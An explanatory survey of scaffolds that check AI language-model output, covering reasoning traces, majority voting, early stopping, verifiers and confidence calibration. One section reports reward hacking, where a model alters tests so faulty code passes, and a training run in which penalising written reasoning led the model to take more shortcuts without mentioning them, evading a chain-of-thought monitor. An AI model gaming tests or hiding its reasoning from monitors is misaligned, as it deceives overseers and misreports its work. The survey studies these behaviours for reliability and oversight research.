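# How AI systems check their own work: reasoning traces, voting, confidence estimates, verifiers and multi-agent review, and what they gain, get wrong and cost

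## What a checking scaffold is and what it is meant to fix

A checking scaffold is a program built around an AI language model to catch the model's mistakes before anyone relies on them. It can have the model try the same problem again or review its own answer, run a test suite, or have a different model review the work. Developers build these programs because language models' error rates, though tolerable for a single answer, are too high for a job of several hundred steps.

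### Calls, agents and scaffolds

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. A model call is one request and its reply. For each position in the reply, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at zero the software takes the most likely token. Even at zero, the output is not exactly repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it and still got different outcomes on repeated runs. They attributed the variation to causes such as the rounding of sums in the hardware and the number of other requests on the server.

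A model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it act in a loop through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes one round of the loop: the program collects an observation from the environment, fetches relevant notes from memory, has the model propose an action, validates the proposal and executes it. The validation step is the natural place for a check because the action has not yet been executed.

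The program that runs all this is the scaffold, or harness. It controls which model calls are made, their order, and what happens to the outputs. A design that has the model work through the same task several times uses several passes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define an agent as a model plus its harness. Including the harness makes sense because it can directly affect the result. They scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator assigns work to other agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then output a final answer that no agent had written.

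### Right on average and right every time

Accuracy is the share of tasks that a system gets right on average. Reliability is stricter, requiring the system to be right every time, both across different tasks and on repeats of the same one. Suppose two systems each average 80% on a hundred tasks. The first solves the same eighty on every attempt and always fails the other twenty. The second has an 80% chance of solving any task on any attempt. They are equally accurate, but only with the first can a user learn which tasks to avoid giving it.

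Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times, taking the share p of attempts that succeed, and averaging (2p − 1)^2 over the tasks. The steady system scores 1, the erratic one scores 0.36, and a system that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0. A system that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without accuracy beside it. They applied this and eleven other measures to 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo of 2024 to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 of 2026. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems that required web browsing and work with files, and 26 simulated customer-service requests, each run five times. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant problems. Smaller models were often at least as consistent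 as larger ones. The study used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a different scaffold might give different results.

Chance is only part of the reason an agent may succeed at a task once and fail on the next try. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that operate a desktop computer. They examined randomness during execution, ambiguity in the instructions, and variation in the agent's approach from run to run, and found that both the wording of the task and the varying approach affect reliability. Re-running a task can't resolve an instruction that has two readings, so someone has to ask the user which one they meant.

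How much errors matter depends on whether someone reviews the output before it is used. A coding assistant can be wrong one time in ten and still be useful if a programmer reviews its suggestions. If an unattended system that issues refunds fails as often, its errors reach customers directly. Some benchmarks for unattended use therefore report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

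### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has N steps that must all be right, and each step is right with probability p independently of the others, the whole task is right with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The probability of success first drops below one half at 69 steps.

The same formula gives the number of steps, N, that a system can complete at a chosen success rate q. If ε is the error rate per step, solving (1 − ε)^N = q for N gives roughly ln(1/q)/ε, so the achievable task length is inversely proportional to the error rate. At a 50% success rate, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that length from about 69 steps to about 693. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to explain how the length of tasks that models complete can rise exponentially while their error rate slowly approaches zero.

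The formula assumes that every step is necessary, all steps are equally hard, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. In practice, errors are far from independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, analysed 2,518 agent runs, most of them with human-checked labels on every step. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For computer use through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this difference may arise only because hard tasks produce many errors. But Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy, so at least part of the effect is causal.

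On the software figures alone, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, a quarter of 28-step runs (the average length in that part of the data) would be error-free. Because the errors cluster, about 43% would be error-free, but the rest would be much worse than the average suggests. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulated vending business, where capable models made a profit in most runs but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The survey concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model, not an established law.

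Direct tests support this. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 episodes from ten models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks four times as long, but the model solved only 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* interprets such gaps as a sign that errors persist from step to step. However, the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to only 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly 34% that the formula predicts. Faster-than-expected decay therefore seems to be a trait of particular models rather than of long tasks in general.

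Repair affects a run's chance of survival more than anything else. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated or beyond rescue. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten is not beyond rescue after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about six in ten survive, nearly all of them clean. These parameters are illustrative, and actual agents seem to be closer to the pessimistic end. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, only 30.5% of those with a first mistake went on to solve the task.

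### Two ways for a check to fail

Repair depends on a checker that can tell right from wrong, and the checker also makes mistakes. For example, suppose a pharmacist checks 1,000 prescriptions, 50 of which contain an error. She stops 40 of the faulty ones and lets 10 through, so her false-accept rate is 20%. She also holds back 19 of the 950 sound ones, a false-reject rate of 2%. Patients receive 941 of the 1,000 prescriptions, a yield of 94.1%, and the share with errors falls from 5% to about 1.1%.

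The three numbers should be read together. A pharmacist who refuses everything has a false-accept rate of zero and a yield of zero. Error rates alone also aren't enough to judge how safe an approved prescription is. If half of the prescriptions from a careless clinic are wrong, the original pharmacist, with the same error rates as before, passes 100 faulty ones along with 490 sound ones, and about one approved prescription in six is wrong. The same applies to a verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. If its error rates stay the same but more of the answers it checks are wrong, a larger share of the answers it approves will be wrong.

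### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

People have tried to get reliable results from unreliable parts since the beginning of electronic computing. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) proposed feeding the same data to three identical machines and taking the majority result, in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. If each machine errs independently with probability η, at least two err with probability 3η^2 − 2η^3, so an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%.

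The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability ε, and each of the three machines voting is independently wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η^2 − 2η^3). Repeating the procedure cannot push the error rate below ε; it settles slightly higher, near ε + 3ε^2. If ε reaches one sixth, each further round of voting makes the output less reliable, until it is no better than a coin toss.

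Redundancy also required a lot of hardware. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run eight hours between errors, using parts that fail once in 200 operations, von Neumann calculated that each line would need about 14,000 copies. He judged this impractical with the technology of the day. However, the hardware required grows only slightly faster than the circuit itself. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) states the result in modern terms, giving the reliable version of a circuit with N gates a size proportional to N log N.

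All of this depends on the parts failing independently. Von Neumann worried that a fault could circulate and persist in a network with feedback, and he proposed randomly shuffling the wires between stages to keep errors independent. The worry is greater for language models than for vacuum tubes, because copies of one model share their training and may well make the same mistakes, called correlated errors.

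The old method works very well when errors are independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had the small model gpt-4.1-mini solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each model call handled a single move, and the scaffold kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. It finished without an error. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never erred on the same move, so their errors were close to independent. The task also suited the method because the prompt supplied the strategy and every move had exactly one right answer for the votes to converge on.

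### Four families of check

Most office work is harder to check. Suppose a tenant's lawyer wants to know the last day for giving notice under a lease, and a model has proposed a date. The scaffold can check that date in four ways, which can be combined.

It can draw parallel samples by asking the model the same question ten times independently and returning the most common date. This is called self-consistency when each answer includes reasoning. It can ask the same model to revise its first answer by finding and fixing any mistakes. It can call a separate verifier, such as a calendar program, a second model or a paralegal, to accept or reject the date. Or it can divide the job among several agents, so that one extracts the clauses, another computes the date, a third reviews the result, and an orchestrator combines their work.

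Which of these checks helps depends on what went wrong and what information the check uses. If the model usually gets the sum right but makes a mistake in one of ten samples, the other nine will outvote it. If the model misreads the notice clause every time, all ten samples agree on the wrong date, and a revision is likely to start from the same misreading. The calendar program catches bad arithmetic but not a misread clause. A reviewing agent that opens an amendment at the back of the file can catch an error that all the other checks miss, but one that reads only another agent's summary probably can't.

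Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, makes a similar point about software. He considers self-checking the weakest arrangement but makes an exception for the coding tool Cursor, whose agent writes code for a screen, runs it, takes a screenshot and compares the picture with the request. The same model does the checking, but the screenshot gives it new information. He bases his argument on a comparison of designs, not an experiment. Data from Rahman and colleagues fit this view. In software engineering, the agents' own reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet 72% of the runs with a mistake succeeded because failing tests and error messages exposed the fault. In terminal work, the agents usually noticed the mistake but had no such feedback to confirm a fix, and only 19% of the runs recovered. The two kinds of task differ in other ways,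 so feedback may not explain the whole gap.

New information also doesn't help if nothing acts on it. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. It found that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those no agent had acted on the evidence. This suggests that a check is useful when it brings in information the first answer lacked and the scaffold lets that information change the answer.

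## Step-by-step reasoning, repeated sampling and voting

A model can check its work without outside help by writing out its reasoning before it answers, or by solving the same problem several times and taking a vote. Neither method adds new evidence, but both can raise accuracy. Writing out the reasoning helps because a quick answer rarely uses everything the model can work out. Voting helps because a single random sample is an unreliable indicator of the answer the model gives most often.

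### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering it. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it produces, so a model that must answer immediately has to do all the work within its first few tokens. Asked for 48 × 37, it has to choose the first digit of the answer before writing down any of the calculation. If it instead starts by writing 48 × 30 = 1,440 and 48 × 7 = 336, it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text it uses to produce the next token. The steps add no outside facts, but they let the model build on its earlier results, which it does as readily when those results are wrong as when they are correct.

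Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solved more problems when the prompt included a few worked examples with written-out steps for them to imitate. The same year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without examples. Developers later trained models to reason this way through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the token choices in the better attempts more likely. Models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025), are called reasoning models, and they write long traces without a special prompt. When the program scores only the final answer, training favours text that tends to come before right answers, whether or not each statement in it is true.

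Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in size and training data as well, so comparing the two shows little about the effect of reasoning itself. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with reasoning switched on or off. The models attempted each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 set eight times. The 8-billion-parameter version got at least two of the eight attempts wrong on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with reasoning on.

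### Changes of mind in mid-reasoning

Reasoning traces sometimes contain phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate" before the model tries a new approach, which looks like the model catching its own mistake. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether such changes are associated with better answers. They trained small models by reinforcement learning on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, saved copies throughout training, and collected more than a million traces. They then used GPT-4o to label the traces in which the model had switched strategies. Its labels agreed well with human annotators'.

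Changes of course occurred in only about 6% of traces and did not become more common with training. In maths, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right answer in 14.4% of traces with a change of course and 32.7% of those without. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 28.2% and 66.1%. Part of the difference arises because models change course more often on problems they find hard. In a regression that compared attempts at the same problem, the smaller model's gap fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course lowers accuracy, since a model has more reason to try something else when an attempt has already gone wrong. On crosswords, traces with a change of course were right more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustment.

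These results come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The paper gives conflicting rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another, so it offers little guidance on large reasoning models. The labelling also depended on explicit verbal cues, so it would miss any correction the model made without such a cue.

Prompting a model to reconsider worked better than the spontaneous changes. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran each maths problem a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Running the problem again without the instruction would leave average accuracy unchanged, so the gain came from the instruction or the extra reasoning it prompted. But their counts show that the second pass changed about 23% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 23% of the wrong ones. Accuracy rose because two thirds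 of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that got more than half the problems right at first would have lost accuracy.

### What a checker can learn from the trace

A written trace gives a separate checker more evidence than the answer alone. A reviewer can find the line where a sum went wrong, or see that the model relied on an assumption the user never made. The trace can also reveal reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by altering a test so faulty code passes. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced reasoning model for reward hacking during training. GPT-4o caught it much more reliably when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The paper leaves open whether a trace includes everything that led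 to an answer.

A trace can also become less informative if training penalises what it contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was not used for any production model, so these figures are not measurements of Gemini 4 Argon itself.

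Such a trace could mislead readers about how often the model takes shortcuts. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that it took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, it took 126 by the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen shortcuts fall from 89 to about 80, although the total rose.

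### Self-consistency

Reasoning varies from one attempt to the next, and a scaffold can use that variation by taking a vote over several reasoned answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google proposed this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. The scaffold draws N samples at a temperature above zero (typically 0.7 to 1.0) so that the reasoning differs. It extracts the final answer from each sample, converts it to a standard form so that "1/2" and "0.5" match, and counts only the final answers, not the reasoning. The N calls can run at the same time because none depends on another.

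Early gains from voting were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, solved 56.5% of the school math word problems in the GSM8K benchmark with one chain of thought per problem, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains.

The classical argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a particular group of k voters is right and everyone else is wrong is p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k). There are C(N, k) such groups, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from N. The majority is right whenever k is more than half of N, so its accuracy is

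P = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over every k greater than N/2.

With five voters, the sum has three terms, for three, four and five right votes:

P = 10p^3(1 − p)^2 + 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5.

If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the probabilities that exactly three, four or five are right are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the probabilities are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and the majority is right about 32% of the time. Voting therefore moves accuracy further from 50%, raising it when each voter is usually right and lowering it when each is usually wrong.

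The effect grows with more voters. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives a standard bound: for p above one half, the majority of N voters is wrong with probability at most exp(−2N(p − 1/2)^2). At p = 60%, this guarantees that a majority of 231 voters is wrong less than 1% of the time. If language models behaved like Condorcet's voters, a scaffold could make any model that was right more than half the time almost perfect by sampling it more.

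### Why one model is not a jury

The software draws each sample separately, but every sample answers the same question. The formula therefore applies to one question at a time, with p as the model's chance of answering that question correctly. This chance varies a great deal between questions, so a developer who uses the model's benchmark average as p gets a misleading result.

Suppose a benchmark consists of yes-or-no questions. The model is right 80% of the time on half of them and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 62.5%. Taking a majority vote over five samples raises accuracy to 94.2% on the first half and lowers it to 40.7% on the second, for an average of 67.4%. Applying the formula to the 62.5% average would wrongly predict 72.5%. With more votes, accuracy approaches 100% on the first half and zero on the second, so overall accuracy falls back towards 50%, below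 that of a single sample. Chen and colleagues described this rise and fall in 2024. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) extends the analysis to any mixture of difficulties and shows that accuracy can switch between rising and falling many times as votes are added.

When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the most common answer wins even without a majority. As samples accumulate, the share giving each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this and shows that accuracy on a whole benchmark levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that accuracy always improves with the number of samples, but this holds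 only if the right answer is the model's most likely one on every question where more samples could still change the vote.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this account on 13 open models with between 3 and 20 billion parameters. For each question, they estimated how often a model gave each answer and used those frequencies to predict the accuracy of votes with up to 30 samples. Across 650 combinations of model, task and number of votes, the predictions differed from the observed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average.

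### Why scattered mistakes help

Voting can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in 30% of samples, and the other 70% are split evenly among fourteen wrong answers, 5% each. With enough samples, the right answer will almost certainly get the most votes. But if 40% of samples give the same wrong answer, for example because they all drop a minus sign, that answer will almost certainly win, even though the model is still right 30% of the time.

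The outcome of a vote therefore depends on how many wrong samples agree with each other, as well as on how many samples are right. Three right answers out of ten win if the other seven all differ, but lose if four of those seven agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) notes that a developer who records only whether each sample was right, and not which answers matched, generally cannot work out afterwards how accurate a vote would have been.

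Bay and Yearick measured the effect using a public set of samples in which Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, attempted each MATH-500 problem 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Most samples were right on only 20% of the problems, but voting got 45% right, so over half of its successes came from problems on which most samples were wrong. Voting barely improved after about 64 samples. At least one of the 256 attempts was right on 88% of the problems, so on nearly half the benchmark the model produced a correct answer that voting did not select.

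When at least one sample is right, the vote is more likely to be right with a stronger model. Bay and Yearick had 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K. Voting raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77% with one sample to 87%, and Llama-3-70B's from 93% to 97%. Both models produced the right answer at least once on practically every problem, but some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since 10,000 tries give a model many chances to guess a small whole number.

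The number of samples needed to settle a vote depends on Δ, the difference in probability between the model's most likely answer and the next most likely. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that about 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ^2 samples are enough for the most likely answer to come first with probability 1 − δ. For 95% certainty, that is 150 samples when the lead is 20 percentage points and 600 when it is 10. These figures are guarantees, and far fewer samples often suffice, but the number needed rises steeply as the lead shrinks. Taking more samples does not help if the most likely answer is wrong.

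### The gain on reasoning models

PaLM-540B had a lot of room to improve, and its mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. Current models make fewer mistakes, but they seem more likely to repeat the same ones. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off at two sizes on five benchmarks, taking eight samples per question. He measured the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same question match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter version on MATH-500. Because reasoning also changes which questions a model gets wrong, he repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes often got wrong. One comparison then had too few questions left, but reasoning still raised the probability in the other nine.

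This should make voting less useful for reasoning models, and their raw gain on MATH-500 was smaller. Going from one sample to eight added 1.1 percentage points for the four reasoning configurations in the study and 3.5 for the four non-reasoning ones. But Althoubi warns against reading much into this difference, because the reasoning models already scored about 95% and had little left to gain. Both groups achieved a quarter of the improvement still available to them. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models achieved a larger share, 16% against 9%.

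Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, so they are harder to outvote, but it also reduces the number of questions on which the model is usually wrong. These two effects seem to offset each other. Averaged over the ten comparisons, at most three of eight samples were right on 37% of questions with reasoning off and on 14% with it on. On those difficult questions, the vote still found the right answer in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, a difference too uncertain to rely on. In 280 tests, weighting votes by the model's apparent confidence was never significantly better than a plain count.

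Fortuna and Bertalanič found what looks like the opposite pattern. Going from one sample to 30 added 7.2 and 2.8 percentage points for the two models that reasoned before answering, and between −1.0 and +1.0 for the other eleven. The difference comes from the study's prompt, which told the models to answer first and explain afterwards. Only those two reasoned beforehand anyway. The other eleven had no written steps before the answer to vary, so their samples were close to copies. Raising the temperature for Qwen2.5-7B made the right answer turn up more often among the samples, but the extra variety was spread over wrong answers and the vote was no more accurate. Voting seems to need reasoning that can vary between samples, and to help less as that reasoning becomes more reliable.

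Voting often makes results worse on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written for graduate-level experts. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and on 65.7% for a Llama model. The Llama model was barely better than guessing even without voting, so the Qwen result is more informative. The questions also have only four options, which makes wrong answers more likely to match each other.

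*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gain from voting on newer models levels off after a few samples, and that accuracy sometimes falls with many samples. It attributes the falls to noise on problems that the model had already solved. Althoubi's data cast doubt on this explanation, at least for the models he tested, because voting produced a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time on questions that the models mostly got right. Questions on which a wrong answer leads are a likelier cause, because each added sample makes failure on them more certain. Either way, the paper's advice to reserve voting for problems that are difficult for the model is sensible. It should also be possible to leave out problems that the model consistently gets wrong, but that is much harder.

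### Deciding when to stop

Drawing a fixed number of samples wastes computation on easy questions. In a vote of nine, the scaffold can stop as soon as one answer has five votes, because the remaining samples can't change the result. If a model is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, stopping early takes the average from nine samples to about 5.6.

Another rule is to stop when one answer is a set number of votes ahead, as Meyerson and colleagues did with a lead of three in the Towers of Hanoi. Its accuracy is easy to derive when there are two possible answers. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and the first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. That ratio is the same for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

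p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each sample is right 60% of the time and sampling stops when one answer leads the other by three votes, the final answer is right 77% of the time after an average of about eight samples. A fixed vote of nine samples is right 73% of the time. The adaptive rule does better with slightly fewer samples on average because it stops early when the votes agree and continues when they are close.

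More elaborate methods try to predict how many samples a question needs. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one that bases the number on the question's predicted difficulty. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proposes drawing a small first batch, using it to estimate how far ahead the leading answer is, and dividing the remaining budget between questions based on those estimates.

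None of these rules test whether the leading answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time reaches a lead of three after three samples, as fast as the rule allows. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that using the best number of samples for each question, between 1 and 64, would raise accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single sample, although part of that gain comes from choosing the number with hindsight. Rules based on how far the samples agreed achieved none of this gain, and their accuracy was within 0.2 points of a plain vote of 64.

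A scaffold can also investigate further when the winning answer has only a weak lead. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studied three ways of replacing the winning answer on competition maths: more reasoning by the same model, running a program, and reasoning by a different model. It separates rescues, where a right answer replaces a wrong one, from regressions, where a wrong answer replaces a right one. With programs, different cut-offs for what counted as a weak lead gave similar gains in accuracy but different numbers of regressions, so a developer who compared only accuracy would miss this difference.

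### Answers that are hard to count

Voting requires a program that can tell whether two answers match. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* notes that when it is unclear whether answers are equivalent, more votes can produce a confident shared error. Two correct programs, for example, rarely have the same text, so counting identical ones would usually give each program a single vote. A scaffold can instead run the programs on the same inputs, group those that produce the same outputs, and choose the largest group. That group will be wrong if most of the programs are based on the same misreading of the specification.

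An essay or a legal summary has no single final answer to compare across samples. A scaffold could split ten summaries of a lease into separate claims and keep the claims that appear in most of the summaries, which would probably remove an invented clause that appeared only once. But this requires deciding whether "two months' notice" and "notice by the end of October" are the same claim, and if a model does this, its errors affect the count. The method also discards a true and important point that appears in only one summary. Comparing samples also can't show whether an essay is well argued, because the samples don't contain an answer to that question.

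A scaffold can average numerical estimates even if no two match. If a model's estimates for a question are off by b on average and vary around that average with variance σ^2, the mean of N estimates has an expected squared error of b^2 + σ^2/N. Taking more samples shrinks only the second term. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested ten models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in powers of ten, and the shared error b accounted for about 87% of the total. A single estimate was within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 estimates was within that range 33.4% of the time. Some of the reference answers were implausible, but leaving out the doubtful questions gave a similarly small rise, from 40.9% to 43.6%. On the remaining questions, at least one of the 30 estimates was within a factor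 of ten 70.8% of the time, but averaging can't identify it.

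## Estimating confidence and withholding doubtful answers

A vote always returns an answer, even when the samples are badly split. A scaffold can instead give each answer a confidence score, deliver the ones that score well, and withhold the rest or send them to a person. Scoring can filter out wrong answers but not correct them, and it helps only if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones, which is often not the case for agents.

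### Four ways to get a score

The confidence score that takes the least computation comes from token probabilities. The model already produces these, so a scaffold only has to multiply the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, usually with an adjustment for length. But the result partly measures how predictable the wording was. A model may put almost all its probability on answers that give a lease's notice period as two months and still split it among a dozen wordings, each with a low probability.

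Reasoning can also make token probabilities a poor guide to correctness. A reasoning model's trace usually contains the final answer before the model writes it out, so the model copies it with near certainty whether or not it is right. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six confidence signals. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer tokens raised the predicted chance of correctness with reasoning off but lowered it with reasoning on.

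A scaffold can also ask the model how confident it is. It can request a percentage, or ask whether a proposed answer is true and read the probability the model assigns to the token "True", a method known as P(True). Requesting a percentage works even when the provider hides token probabilities, but the reply is only generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

The third score is agreement, the share of samples that match the most common answer. If nine of ten samples give 31 October, the score is 0.9. Self-consistency produces this score as a by-product. Agreement was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study, and a formula that combined it with five others did no better on the four benchmarks he had not used to fit it.

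Agreement is hard to count when the answers are sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method samples ten answers to a question and uses a language model to compare them. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The score, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

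SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c), summed over every group c,

where p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for p(c).

Ten answers about the notice period in a lease might all be worded differently, with six meaning two months, three meaning three months and one meaning one month. Their semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten meant two months, it would be zero. A program that compared only the wording would find ten different answers in both cases and compute an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30.

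The grouping can also go wrong. A LLaMA 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often answers are right. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

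Two models can be equally accurate but differ in how well their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose each gets 70 of 100 questions right. The first gives every answer 70% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which 30 answers are wrong. The second gives 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one. Its confidence is much too high, but a developer who knew this pattern could remove every error by discarding answers below 90%.

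The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its answers that are right, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The first model has an error of zero. The second has a gap of 5 percentage points on 70 answers and 85 points on 30, so its error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29.

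Researchers measure discrimination by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, and the second has a perfect 1.

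Calibration is the easier of the two to repair. With enough labelled examples, a developer can fit a curve that converts each stated confidence into a realistic one. But if the conversion keeps the scores in the same order, the AUROC doesn't change. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex estimated how likely code fixes by the same model were to work. Rescaling these estimates cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But their AUROC was only 0.58, so the rescaled estimates still barely separated working fixes from broken ones.

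Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for an entropy based on exact wording. They used LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models with at most 70 billion parameters, all far behind current ones. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the order might differ today. They also adapted semantic entropy to longer texts. They split biographies written by GPT-4 into single claims, turned each claim into questions, and had the model answer them afresh. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

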